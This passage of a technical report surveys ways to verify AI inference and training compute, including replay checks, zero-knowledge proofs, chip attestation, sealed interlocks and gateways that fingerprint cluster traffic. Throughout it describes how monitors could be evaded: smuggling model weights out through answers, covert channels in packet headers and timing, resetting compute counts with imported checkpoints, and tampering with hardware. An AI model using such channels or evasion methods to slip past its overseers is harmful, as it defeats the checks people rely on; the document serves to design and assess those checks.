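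With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the declared one almost perfectly. The provider does no extra work beyond using the agreed seed. The verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as efficient as generating it token by token.

For one model, the test was worse at detecting a slight change in the amount of randomness when both A100 and H200 chips were accepted as honest. A verifier working across operators would do better to set a separate tolerance for each type of chip.

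Any remaining tolerance also leaves some room to hide information in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to attackers who try to smuggle a model's weights out of a server by hiding them in its answers. Cankaya notes that such statistical tests can limit the amount of hidden data but cannot eliminate it.

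Exact replay would remove the remaining room for differences between the declared and re-run results. In Cankaya's tests, inference was exactly repeatable without special settings, except in a few programs that added numbers in no fixed order. To repeat it, the verifier needs to know the chip model, the weights, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the number of requests changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step.

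Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the result. It reproduced a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters, and matched blocks of that model on four types of Nvidia chip. For a service that handles 2 trillion tokens a day, he estimates that checking 3,200 random requests would take about a hundred-thousandth of the service's compute. This would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one request in a thousand. About 30 processors would be enough, even though imitating a chip is slow.

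### The burden on honest operators

Some engineers object that exact replay is too demanding for a whole fleet. The mathematical libraries, the links between chips, the data pipeline and all custom code must behave predictably at the same time, and any update can break this. Honest operators would bear this burden as well as dishonest ones, and might move serious work to chips outside the scheme.

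*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for deterministic inference in which operators must, among other things, fix the exact CUDA and driver versions and disable automatic tuning. These restrictions mean the verifier only has to compare two strings of bytes.

The objection looks weak for inference. Cankaya got exact matches from unmodified software, and developers want repeatable results anyway because they make faults easier to trace. Changing the software can slow inference, but estimates of how much vary. One set of programs that gives the same answer however many requests run together was about 20% slower, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its version is only slightly slower.

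Training is harder to reproduce exactly, and Cankaya did not test it. The backward pass and gradient exchange often use operations with no fixed order, although predictable alternatives exist. If the example run also lost 20% of its speed, it would take 25% longer and cost nearly $35 million more, over three times the combined cost of reruns and storage under the approximate method.

An operator could save a copy of the software used for each run and then update its fleet as usual. It would still need access to the old type of chip, or a program that imitates it. Until someone measures the overhead on a large run, approximate comparison with a tight tolerance seems more realistic for existing clusters, and exact replay more suitable for new runs whose operators agree to it in advance.

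### Where the reruns take place

Rerunning a segment requires the developer's weights, data and code. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove this requirement, but for now the segment has to be rerun somewhere that the verifier can trust the result and the developer can trust that its secrets will not leave. Shavit's scheme assumed a cluster that both sides trust. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes two alternatives. In both, one side supplies the machines and the other controls the enclosure around them.

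| Arrangement | Risk for the prover | Risk for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A jointly secured cluster | The verifier may have found a way to extract data | The prover may have found a way to falsify results |
| The prover's machines in the verifier's enclosure | The enclosure may leak secrets to the verifier | The machines may return a prepared answer |
| The verifier's machines in the prover's enclosure | The machines may hide secrets in their output | The prover may tamper with the machines or the result |

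A domestic regulator could probably use a jointly secured cluster built from commercial chips and run by an independent organisation. Rival states would struggle to agree on which chips to trust. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, advises against trying to build complex processors that both sides would trust. It proposes an isolated room at the prover's site where each side has its own machines.

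In this design, powerful but untrusted chips rerun the work without being given the prover's claimed answer. A much simpler device, which its owner can examine thoroughly, compares their answer with the claimed one. Each side checks the other's result, and only an agreed message, such as pass or fail, leaves the room through a monitored link. Exact replay is especially useful here, because otherwise the two sides' machines could disagree even if neither side cheated. The design is a working draft, and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also offers only a plan for a prototype.

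The room would have to be fairly large to rerun parts of a training run. A single 14-terabyte checkpoint of the example's model would fill about 175 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed for calculations. With checkpoints every 26 minutes, rerunning 300 segments would take 1,000 chips about three and a half months. The sample could be spread over the whole run so that the verifier does not have to wait until the end for all the results.

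A run split between countries might need a room in each. If training data may not cross a border, the verifier can rerun each operator's segments locally and export only the verdicts. On a rented cluster, the developer also has to keep its secrets from the operator, so neither the operator nor the verifier should be able to open the room alone.

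## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a verifier check claims about a training run without rerunning any of it in a guarded room. The developer would keep its weights, data and code private and send only a short file proving a statement such as "this committed procedure, run on this committed data, produced these committed weights and took 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP". The verifier could check the file quickly and would learn nothing beyond the statement.

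A zero-knowledge proof of training would suit a run on rented clusters, where the operators may compete with the developer and with each other. Any of them could check the proof without seeing another company's code or data.

How much stays secret depends on the system. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one that hides the training examples and gradients, and publishes little more than hashes and budgets. The proof fails if the developer trains on text that the agreed rules exclude, skips an update or changes a setting. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs usually reveal the training procedure, because it is built into the program that checks them. Many developers consider that procedure a trade secret.

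### How a training step becomes a statement to prove

The prover first writes the step as a list of equations. Take a model with a single weight w, which multiplies an input x to predict a target y. One training step is then

p = w × x,  e = p − y,  g = e × x,  10w′ = 10w − g

where p is the prediction, e the error, g the gradient and w′ the new weight. If w is 2, x is 3 and y is 5, then p is 6, e is 1, g is 3 and w′ is 1.7. The prover commits to these numbers and shows that they satisfy all four equations, without revealing them.

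A training step of a frontier model involves quadrillions of multiplications or more, so proof systems use shortcuts. To check a prover's claim that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, this takes about 5,000 times fewer multiplications than calculating C again. Many published systems use a related method called sumcheck, which can test a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

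### Why proofs have been slow

These shortcuts need exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. Even if C is exactly what an honest chip calculated, A × (B × r) and C × r may round differently, in which case the test would reject C. Earlier systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a calculation slightly different from the one the chips performed. Peigné and colleagues consider this acceptable for running a finished model, but not for showing that a particular training run took place.

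The whole numbers also make the work slower, because proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16 (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). The prover must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. It fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. A full training run repeats such work hundreds of thousands of times.

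The table shows what the published systems have achieved. Most of its figures are self-reported by the developers, as compiled by Xia and colleagues and in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Year | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | 2023 | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
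| Kaizen | 2024 | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| ZKAudit | 2024 | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| zkLLM | 2024 | One pass through a finished language model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One fine-tuning step of a language model | 13 billion | 4 to 5.5 minutes |
| Attestable | 2026 | Running a finished language model | 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens (company's claim) |

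VeriLoRA comes closest to the scale of frontier training, but it covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Peigné and colleagues, citing *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), report that proofs covering the training of every weight have reached models with tens of millions of weights. The model in the three-cluster example is at least 10,000 times as large.

The VeriLoRA paper reported that proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran the system on a model with 7 billion weights, proving took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long. At 5,000 times the original cost, proving the three-cluster run would cost about $700 billion. For now, rerunning samples is far cheaper, at about $10 million including storage.

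Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a finished model's test performance instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, the verifier then chooses test questions, and the proof shows how well the model did on them. The amount of computation does not depend on the length of the training run. They estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations. Such a proof could confirm the result of a safety test, but it is no evidence of how much compute the training used.

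### The design of Peigné, Nguyen and Wang

Peigné and colleagues propose proving only random samples of a training run, and having the chips and network record enough during the run to make those samples meaningful.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers its training procedure, data and starting weights. The procedure itself stays private.
2. The verifier picks random items from the committed data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the committed procedure. This is the "genesis proof".
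3. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between servers, so the record does not depend on the developer alone.
4. Once the hashes are fixed, the verifier picks steps and numbers within them at random. The developer reruns those parts on its own chips and proves that the sampled numbers match the hashes and follow from one another.

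The developer can also attach policy claims at the start, which every later proof then enforces. For a compute limit, each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute of step t, with F(t) ≤ limit

Other possible claims are that the run includes no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flags less than a specified share of the data.

The proofs would cover the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually performed. The matrix shortcut fails for rounded arithmetic, so the verifier instead checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving a sampled step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000.

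That estimate assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, but each step of the three-cluster run processes about 61 million. Each entry in a weight's gradient sums over every token in the batch, so proving a step of that size could take much more work.

Verifying a compute limit takes fewer checks than verifying other claims. If a developer declared 12 trillion tokens but trained on 18.4 trillion, about a third of the steps would use data outside the commitment, and 11 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. Extra steps would show up in the network record. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run.

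### How firm the estimates are

For that $100 million run, Peigné and colleagues project a total overhead of about 2% to 10%. Nobody has yet built the full system, but they expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, which from June 2026 means mid-2029. They compare this with six to ten years for special verification chips.

| Part of the overhead | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
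| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projection for optimised software; 1.6–3.3% for a simpler version |
| Storing weights | Under 0.1% | Calculation |
| Making the proofs | 0.33% | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |

The largest item was at least measured, but it rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the passages of text grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The measurement also leaves out tensor parallelism, which splits single layers between chips. Existing methods for making tensor parallelism repeatable reduce the speed of the links between chips by 64% or more.

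The 0.33% for proofs pays for thousands of small checks but only ten proofs of complete steps. For claims harder to check than a compute limit, the same paper gives a worst case of 500 to 1,000 larger proofs, costing $7–14 million. These would add 7% to 14% to the cost of the run and could take the total overhead well above 10%.

Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems:

| Area | Problems |
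|---|---|
| Proofs | (1) A faster test for rounded matrix products; (2) fewer equations per multiplication; (3) a proof of the backward pass for a language model with at least a million weights |
| Repeatable arithmetic | (4) A repeatable backward pass for attention (the comparison of tokens with one another) that costs under 5%; (5) one way to describe the arithmetic of different makers' chips |
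| Hardware evidence | (6) An open network tap that is fast enough; (7) matching bytes on a cable to numbers in the training; (8) a record of traffic inside a server; (9) telling hardware faults from tampering |
| Wider use | (10) Models that use only some of their weights for each token; (11) reinforcement learning; (12) training at several sites |
| Software | (13) Automatic conversion of training code into the committed procedure |

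They consider problem 3 the riskiest, because failure there would mean redesigning the method. Problem 9 could also be serious, because a single hardware error could make an honest developer fail a check. The memory studies mentioned earlier implied about two errors in the three-cluster run, but Peigné and colleagues cite rates for undetected chip faults that imply roughly 700 to 7,000.

Independent assessments are more cautious. *Beyond Training* (2026), published three months after the design, says that zero-knowledge proofs for running finished models still need research and take too much time and compute to use at frontier scale. Training is harder to prove. Xia and colleagues treat the design's central ideas, such as committing during the run and proving later, as open problems. They also cite a system that records intermediate results during fine-tuning so that protected hardware can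 recheck samples. It slowed training by 11% to 36%, which suggests that the 2% to 10% estimate may be optimistic, though the two systems work differently. Neither assessment tests the 36-month estimate.

### Joining proofs from several clusters

If clusters work one after another, each proof can include the hashes of the starting and final weights and the running total of compute. The proofs fit together if cluster A's final hash matches cluster B's starting hash. In the three-cluster example, the total would be 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after cluster A, 8.3 × 10²⁵ after B and 1.1 × 10²⁶ after C. If the developer had committed to a limit of 10²⁶, it could not produce a valid proof for cluster C's work after about day 25.

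One further proof can then show that all the others are valid. Peigné and colleagues expect the combined proof to be about 200 kilobytes, however long the training run is. Sun and colleagues had already combined proofs from different layers and steps, in any order, for much smaller models.

Each cluster training in parallel would prove that it computed the update it sent from the shared starting weights. Another proof would show that the coordinator merged the updates by the agreed formula and added up the three compute totals. Each proven statement would have to name the cluster and the round so that nobody could reuse a proof. The clusters could have different chips, because each proof could follow the rounding rules of its own hardware. At present, engineers would have to write out those rules by hand for every type of chip.

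The 2026 design does not yet cover either kind of split. It assumes the verifier has a device on every link between servers, but different organisations may control the links between data centres. Problem 12 is how to reconcile the records of several such devices, allow for clock differences, and cope with a site that submits false hashes. The security analysis also contains no general claim about proofs that run at the same time, as they might at three clusters.

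The verifier must also reject the proof if a sampled record is missing, so if one operator deletes its records early, it could invalidate the evidence for the whole run.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof covers only the run that the developer declared, so the verifier also needs ways to detect undeclared work.

The genesis proof shows that training began from the committed weights, but not that those weights were untrained. Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a short seed would settle this. Peigné and colleagues plan a similar check, but it is not part of the basic design.

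As with reruns, a sample can miss a rare change. Checking 1,000 of 300,000 steps gives a 0.3% chance of picking a particular altered step. Missing one step hardly matters when checking a compute limit, since it adds almost nothing to the total, but it could matter when checking for a backdoor.

Even a proof without these gaps is only as reliable as its software. Xia and colleagues changed the model's weights and found that one public version of zkLLM still accepted proofs, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. Operators who rely on each other's proofs would therefore need to agree on one checking program and have independent experts examine it.

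## Trusted hardware that reports what it ran

Proving a training step mathematically takes thousands of times as long as running it. Trusted hardware provides evidence much faster, because the chip that did the work signs a statement about it. The verifier then has to trust the chip, its maker and anyone who has had physical access to it.

### The chain of trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the chain of steps behind it, which begins in the factory.

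1. **Key.** The maker fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the chip can produce one.
2. **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the maker's signature on the firmware and refuses to load unsigned code. Chips with rollback protection also refuse outdated versions, so an operator cannot reinstall firmware with a known flaw.
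3. **Measurement.** Each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, and the chip stores the hashes.
4. **Attestation.** The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes and its current settings.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the hashes against a list of known-good values.

Secure boot limits which firmware can run, and measurement records what ran. A machine will still start with its protected mode switched off, but the attestation will show that setting.

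An AI server needs at least two attestations, because the main processor and the AI chips have separate keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on current Nvidia servers. An Intel processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment whose memory the operator's software cannot read. The processor attests to that machine, and each AI chip attests to itself. The AI chips release the session's encryption keys only if every attestation passes verification.

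The list of known-good values is hard to compile. A chip maker can publish the hashes of its firmware, but only the developer knows what its training program should hash to. Someone the verifier trusts would have to read the program, confirm that it reports accurately, and record its hash. Developers edit their training code often, and every edit changes the hash, so this review would have to be repeated each time. It would be more practical to put the reporting code in a small separate program that rarely changes.

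Measurement at start-up also misses whatever the software loads later. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), describe software from the company EQTY Lab that records all code and data loaded during training and signs the record with a key tied to the attested session. An auditor with the full logs can then check what ran. But this only covers runs that use the software, and it doesn't stop a developer from running something else on other chips.

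### What the hardware supports in late 2026

Nvidia's protected mode has expanded from single chips to whole racks in three generations.

| Generation | What the protected mode covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One chip, or all the connected chips in a server if they serve one customer | Commercial use and published tests |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Groups of one, two, four or eight chips, with encrypted links | Published tests, mostly on up to eight chips |
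| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | A rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors | Nvidia's own description |

Nvidia's protected mode can run across several chips at once. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two protected groups side by side on one Blackwell server, and each group could see only its own two chips. Only months before such tests were published, Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the mode did not yet support several chips. Nvidia says its Rubin platform is in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that the protected mode will run at nearly full speed across the rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting the mode, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. A provider can offer the mode without its customers training frontier models in it.

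Support from other chipmakers is uneven. AMD's main processors can protect a virtual machine much as Intel's do, but Ansari considers this less useful for overseeing frontier AI because the attestation mostly covers the main processor. Google runs some of its consumer AI services in protected environments on its own TPU chips. That may reassure users, but a regulator checking Google would rely on keys that Google put in the chips. A developer like Anthropic, which trains on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, could not give a verifier the same kind of attestation for all of them.

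The best measurements of speed also come from Nvidia hardware. Asad and Grunseid tested the same eight-chip B200 server with protection on and off. Training was 10% to 13% slower with protection, entirely because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Serving a finished model was 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% slower with some standard settings.

Yin and Wang found a similar pattern on the newer B300. Multiplying matrices was 0.2% slower, but serving a model was typically 13% to 27% slower. Most of the slowdown came from copying data between the main processor and the AI chip, as the copying speed fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the lost speed for one model. Both papers come from companies that work on confidential computing, and neither paper tested whether the protection withstands attack.

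If the three-cluster run lost 10% to 13% of its speed, it would cost about $15–21 million more, compared with about $10 million for rerunning samples and storing checkpoints. The extra spending would also protect the developer from the operators, which the developer might want anyway. However, the example uses 55,000 chips, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the links between servers, which carry much of a large run's traffic.

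Yin and Wang point out that attestation cannot fully establish how the chips inside a Blackwell server were connected. The operator's software configures the switches that connect the chips, and attestation covers neither this software nor the switches' routing tables. Asad and Grunseid also note that protected mode disables Nvidia's tools for tracing a chip's work, because those tools could leak secrets. A utilisation meter would therefore have to run inside the protected environment.

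### Workload certificates

Attestation identifies the software on a machine. A workload certificate would go further and describe the work the machine did. O'Gara and colleagues divide its possible contents into three groups.

| Type of certificate | What it would state | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | How many operations the chip performed | A meter that the operator cannot alter |
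| Workload classification | Whether the job was training, serving or something other than AI | Reliable signs that distinguish the jobs |
| Detailed verification | Which model ran, whether the data included prohibited material, or how a safety test turned out | A protected environment that can examine the model or data |

The chip would produce a compute certificate by reading its meter and signing the result with its private key. In the three-cluster example, a chip in cluster C would report about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations a week. The verifier could add up the certificates from all 55,000 chips without estimating utilisation, the weakest input in the hardware formula. The total would include operations spent recalculating results, so the developer would have to justify deducting them.

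Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest is to adapt the counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and traffic. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a determined cheat. The second design scatters thousands of tiny security circuits over the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The third, the FlexHEG approach, uses a separate processor in a sealed enclosure.

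Ansari recommends existing counters for domestic regulation and sealed processors for treaties. He cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

A certificate about training data is harder to produce than one about compute, because in pipeline parallelism only some of the chips receive the text, while the rest receive numbers that other chips calculated from it. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem. Compute certificates have a related weakness, because a chip can sign an accurate count without indicating which other chips contributed to the same model.

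### Counting operations across many chips

FlexHEG addresses this by recording how work passes from one chip to another. Petrie and Aarne propose placing a small "guarantee processor" on the path that all data must take into and out of an accelerator, and sealing both in an enclosure. They call the component on this path an interlock. It can monitor the accelerator from outside, so most of the accelerator's internal workings don't have to be trusted.

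The interlocks would count operations as follows:

1. Each accelerator is switched off and on to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new identifier and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock counts the operations that its accelerator performs. It could use the accelerator's counters, inspect the programs sent to it, or estimate from its power use.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches a log that lists every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
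4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the system, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log. The sum of the entries is the compute that could have contributed to the data.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If two clusters each kept only one running total and added the other's total at every exchange, they would count the same work repeatedly, and their totals would soon be far too high.

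| After exchange | Work actually done | Result with one running total | Result with separate entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 60 |

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for all 55,000 chips in the example would be about 1.5 megabytes. That is small compared with a checkpoint, but it would be a burden if chips sent it with every short message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some points in the network could combine the entries for a group of chips.

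The count includes everything an accelerator did after its last restart, even work unrelated to the model. It can also miss work whose results never left an accelerator, such as generating synthetic text that was rejected, although the EU's total includes that work.

### Data from outside the count

A developer could try to reset the count by importing a checkpoint from an earlier run and labelling it as ordinary data. Each interlock would therefore hash any data that arrived without a log and record its size. An auditor could later confirm that the data was, for example, text written by people.

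The system could instead delay outside data for a fixed time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer running one job after another would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

For runs split in parallel, they suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough. This seems too optimistic now that training can work with few exchanges. If the three clusters exchanged updates every 500 steps, exchanges would be roughly two hours apart, so a few seconds would make almost no difference. The record of unexplained data would be more useful, because even heavily compressed updates would add up to hundreds of terabytes over the run.

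### What exists so far

Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures power, but the full counting system remains a proposal. They wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres then being planned. They estimated that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would replace older ones in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work.

Replacing the network card would be quicker, since data to and from other servers already passes through it. Amazon's Nitro system uses such cards to isolate customers from one another. But traffic between chips in the same server does not pass through the network card, so an interlock there would have to treat the whole server as one unit.

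### Adding other operators

A method of counting compute that works on one operator's cluster will also work across several if the interlocks can authenticate one another and the logs are sent with the data. If the clusters in the example worked in sequence, each checkpoint would come with a certificate for the compute used so far, like the running total in the proofs described earlier.

For this to work, every interlock needs a trustworthy list of the others' public keys. Normally the manufacturer would supply it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that in an international system, each party that monitors the manufacturing could publish its own list, so outsiders could compare them. Before a job starts, the interlocks would receive a plan of which chips may communicate, and would share encryption keys only with those chips. They could also be required to get permission from a central body, which would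 then know about every link between operators.

If the clusters exchange updates through a storage company, the certificate has to stay with the file. If the certificate went missing, the receiving interlock would record the update as unexplained data, but a verifier could still use the update's hash to find the sender's certificate later.

The count fails if even one operator has no interlocks. If cluster C used ordinary chips, the other clusters' certificates would cover only 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. The verifier would have to establish C's share from job records or reruns.

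The log could also reveal how many chips each operator used, which operators may want to keep from competitors. To hide this, a gateway at each cluster could combine the entries for its own chips into one. It would have to keep the entries from other clusters separate to avoid reintroducing the double counting.

Operators would also have to agree on who may update the guarantee processors. If an update needed only one signature, the manufacturer or a single government could change the counting rule for everyone. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring *k* of *n* named parties to approve each update, for example four of five. Minor changes, such as adjusting a limit within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole program.

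### When the owner is the party being checked

Cloud customers use protected environments to keep their data from the operator's software and staff. The hardware's makers mostly assume that a machine's owner will not take it apart to attack it. In verification, the owner may be the prover, and may have the motive and the time to attack it this way.

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the protected environments of leading processor makers. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to stop such attacks, and Nvidia said that physical controls at data centres reduce the risk. Petrie and Aarne had already noted that Nvidia does not claim its protected mode is secure against sophisticated physical tampering. The companies' replies are reasonable for a bank renting chips from a reputable cloud company, but they do not help a verifier whose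 prover controls the building.

As with logs, an attestation from a rented cluster is better evidence than one from a cluster the developer owns, because the developer would need the operator's help to tamper with rented machines. This doesn't apply if the operator is also under suspicion.

The usual defence is to make tampering visible. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras for this, and many data centres already have cameras. A more advanced enclosure has walls containing a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. The enclosure can derive its secret key from those properties, so breaking in destroys the key and stops the chip from signing attestations. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne propose that the enclosure permanently disable the accelerator when it detects a break-in, because a prover who no longer cared about getting caught could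 ignore a broken seal.

Companies have sold small sealed security modules for decades, but AI chips are harder to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Chips also fail and need replacing. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build than one around each chip, but technicians will have to open it more often, and an attacker who gets in can reach every chip.

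Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They do not know how much this would cost per device, which matters because a prover might have to tamper with thousands of chips without leaving a mark on any that inspectors later examine. Ansari argues on similar grounds that enclosures should be required to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than to prevent it perfectly.

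If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they need about twice as many inspections as the earlier sampling formula suggests.

To falsify most of a run's compute certificates, a prover would need to alter most of its chips, but some schemes fail with far fewer altered devices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry updates between two supposedly separate clusters. If 55 of the 55,000 chips did this, inspectors would need to inspect about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding one, even if they recognised every altered chip they inspected. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on devices that handle traffic between clusters.

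### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

A seal can show that nobody has altered a chip since it left the factory, but not that the factory built it honestly. An American verifier might suspect that a Chinese maker had kept copies of its chips' secret keys, and a Chinese verifier could suspect the same of Nvidia.

Petrie and Aarne believe careful design could overcome this. A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and its designers can publish the full plans without revealing an accelerator maker's secrets. Inspectors could then scan a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the plans. The designers could also use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Both sides could inspect the configuration, and the factory would find it harder to plant a useful flaw because it would not know exactly how the user would arrange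 the circuits.

As a further safeguard, each device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result, so a single dishonest manufacturer could not falsify it.

Cankaya argues that the field should stop trying to build complex chips that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could trust and, by his account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

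He would have each side use its own processors and compare the results, as in the isolated room for reruns described earlier. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre, one-way links and physical enclosures. Each side could dismantle samples of these in its own laboratory.

Both proposals cross-check processors against each other, but they differ in what happens when the American and Chinese processors disagree. Under majority voting among three processors, the third manufacturer's chip decides, so both governments have to trust that manufacturer. In Cankaya's design, neither government has to accept a result that its own processor contradicts, but a dishonest side could create false alarms to stall the process.

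Petrie and Aarne's approach would give better evidence about what happened inside each accelerator if someone could build it and both sides accepted it. Cankaya's approach looks more realistic for rival states in the next few years, because they could add it to existing clusters and would not have to agree on a chip. But it requires continuous physical monitoring and exact replay. Its checking devices would sit outside the AI chips, so they would have to rely on the data that enters and leaves the cluster.

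## Watching what enters and leaves a cluster

Hidden work is of little use to a prover unless its results can leave the cluster. A developer who secretly used a declared cluster to train the model from the three-cluster example would still have to get about 2 terabytes of weights out of the building. A verifier could therefore monitor the cluster's traffic instead of its chips. Devices at the edge of the cluster would fingerprint all data entering or leaving, and the verifier would later ask the prover to explain randomly chosen pieces.

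Copying network traffic is routine in other fields. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Frankfurt stock exchange monitors its network with 60 devices that copy and timestamp the traffic. Two rival states would face a harder problem because each would suspect any device the other had built.

### A packet's path through the gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, describes a gateway that neither side has to trust completely. It sits on the links between a cluster and the outside world. Data crosses these links in packets, each with a header (addresses and other delivery details) and a payload (the content). A packet that carries part of a chatbot's answer would pass through these stages:

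1. The gateway cleans the header. The sender can choose some header fields freely, such as the port number, and could use them to send hidden data. Choosing between two port numbers carries one bit per connection, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
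2. The prover and the verifier generate the random numbers jointly, as they would when drawing chips for inspection, because a side that chose them alone could hide data in them. They prepare the numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait.
3. The gateway holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the payloads in groups of an agreed size. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fibre.
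5. A glass splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the light. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that nothing else went out.

The prover also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor uses the timing to send signals. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device did not change the hashes. Both sides can inspect the splitters, so the design avoids the dispute over trusted chips.

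Incoming packets go through the same process in reverse. The gateway normally sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the outside encryption. If the servers also encrypt their internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the keys for later checks.

### Asking the prover to explain the traffic

The prover stores the traffic. When the verifier picks a hash, the prover supplies the matching data and the request that led to it, and a guarded facility reruns the computation. As with reruns of a chatbot's answers, 3,200 of these checks, chosen at random, have a 96% chance of exposing a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. If the prover misreports only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%.

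Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed to keep a year of answers from a service with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In the least efficient case, where every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging, the answers would fill 1,260 petabytes. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

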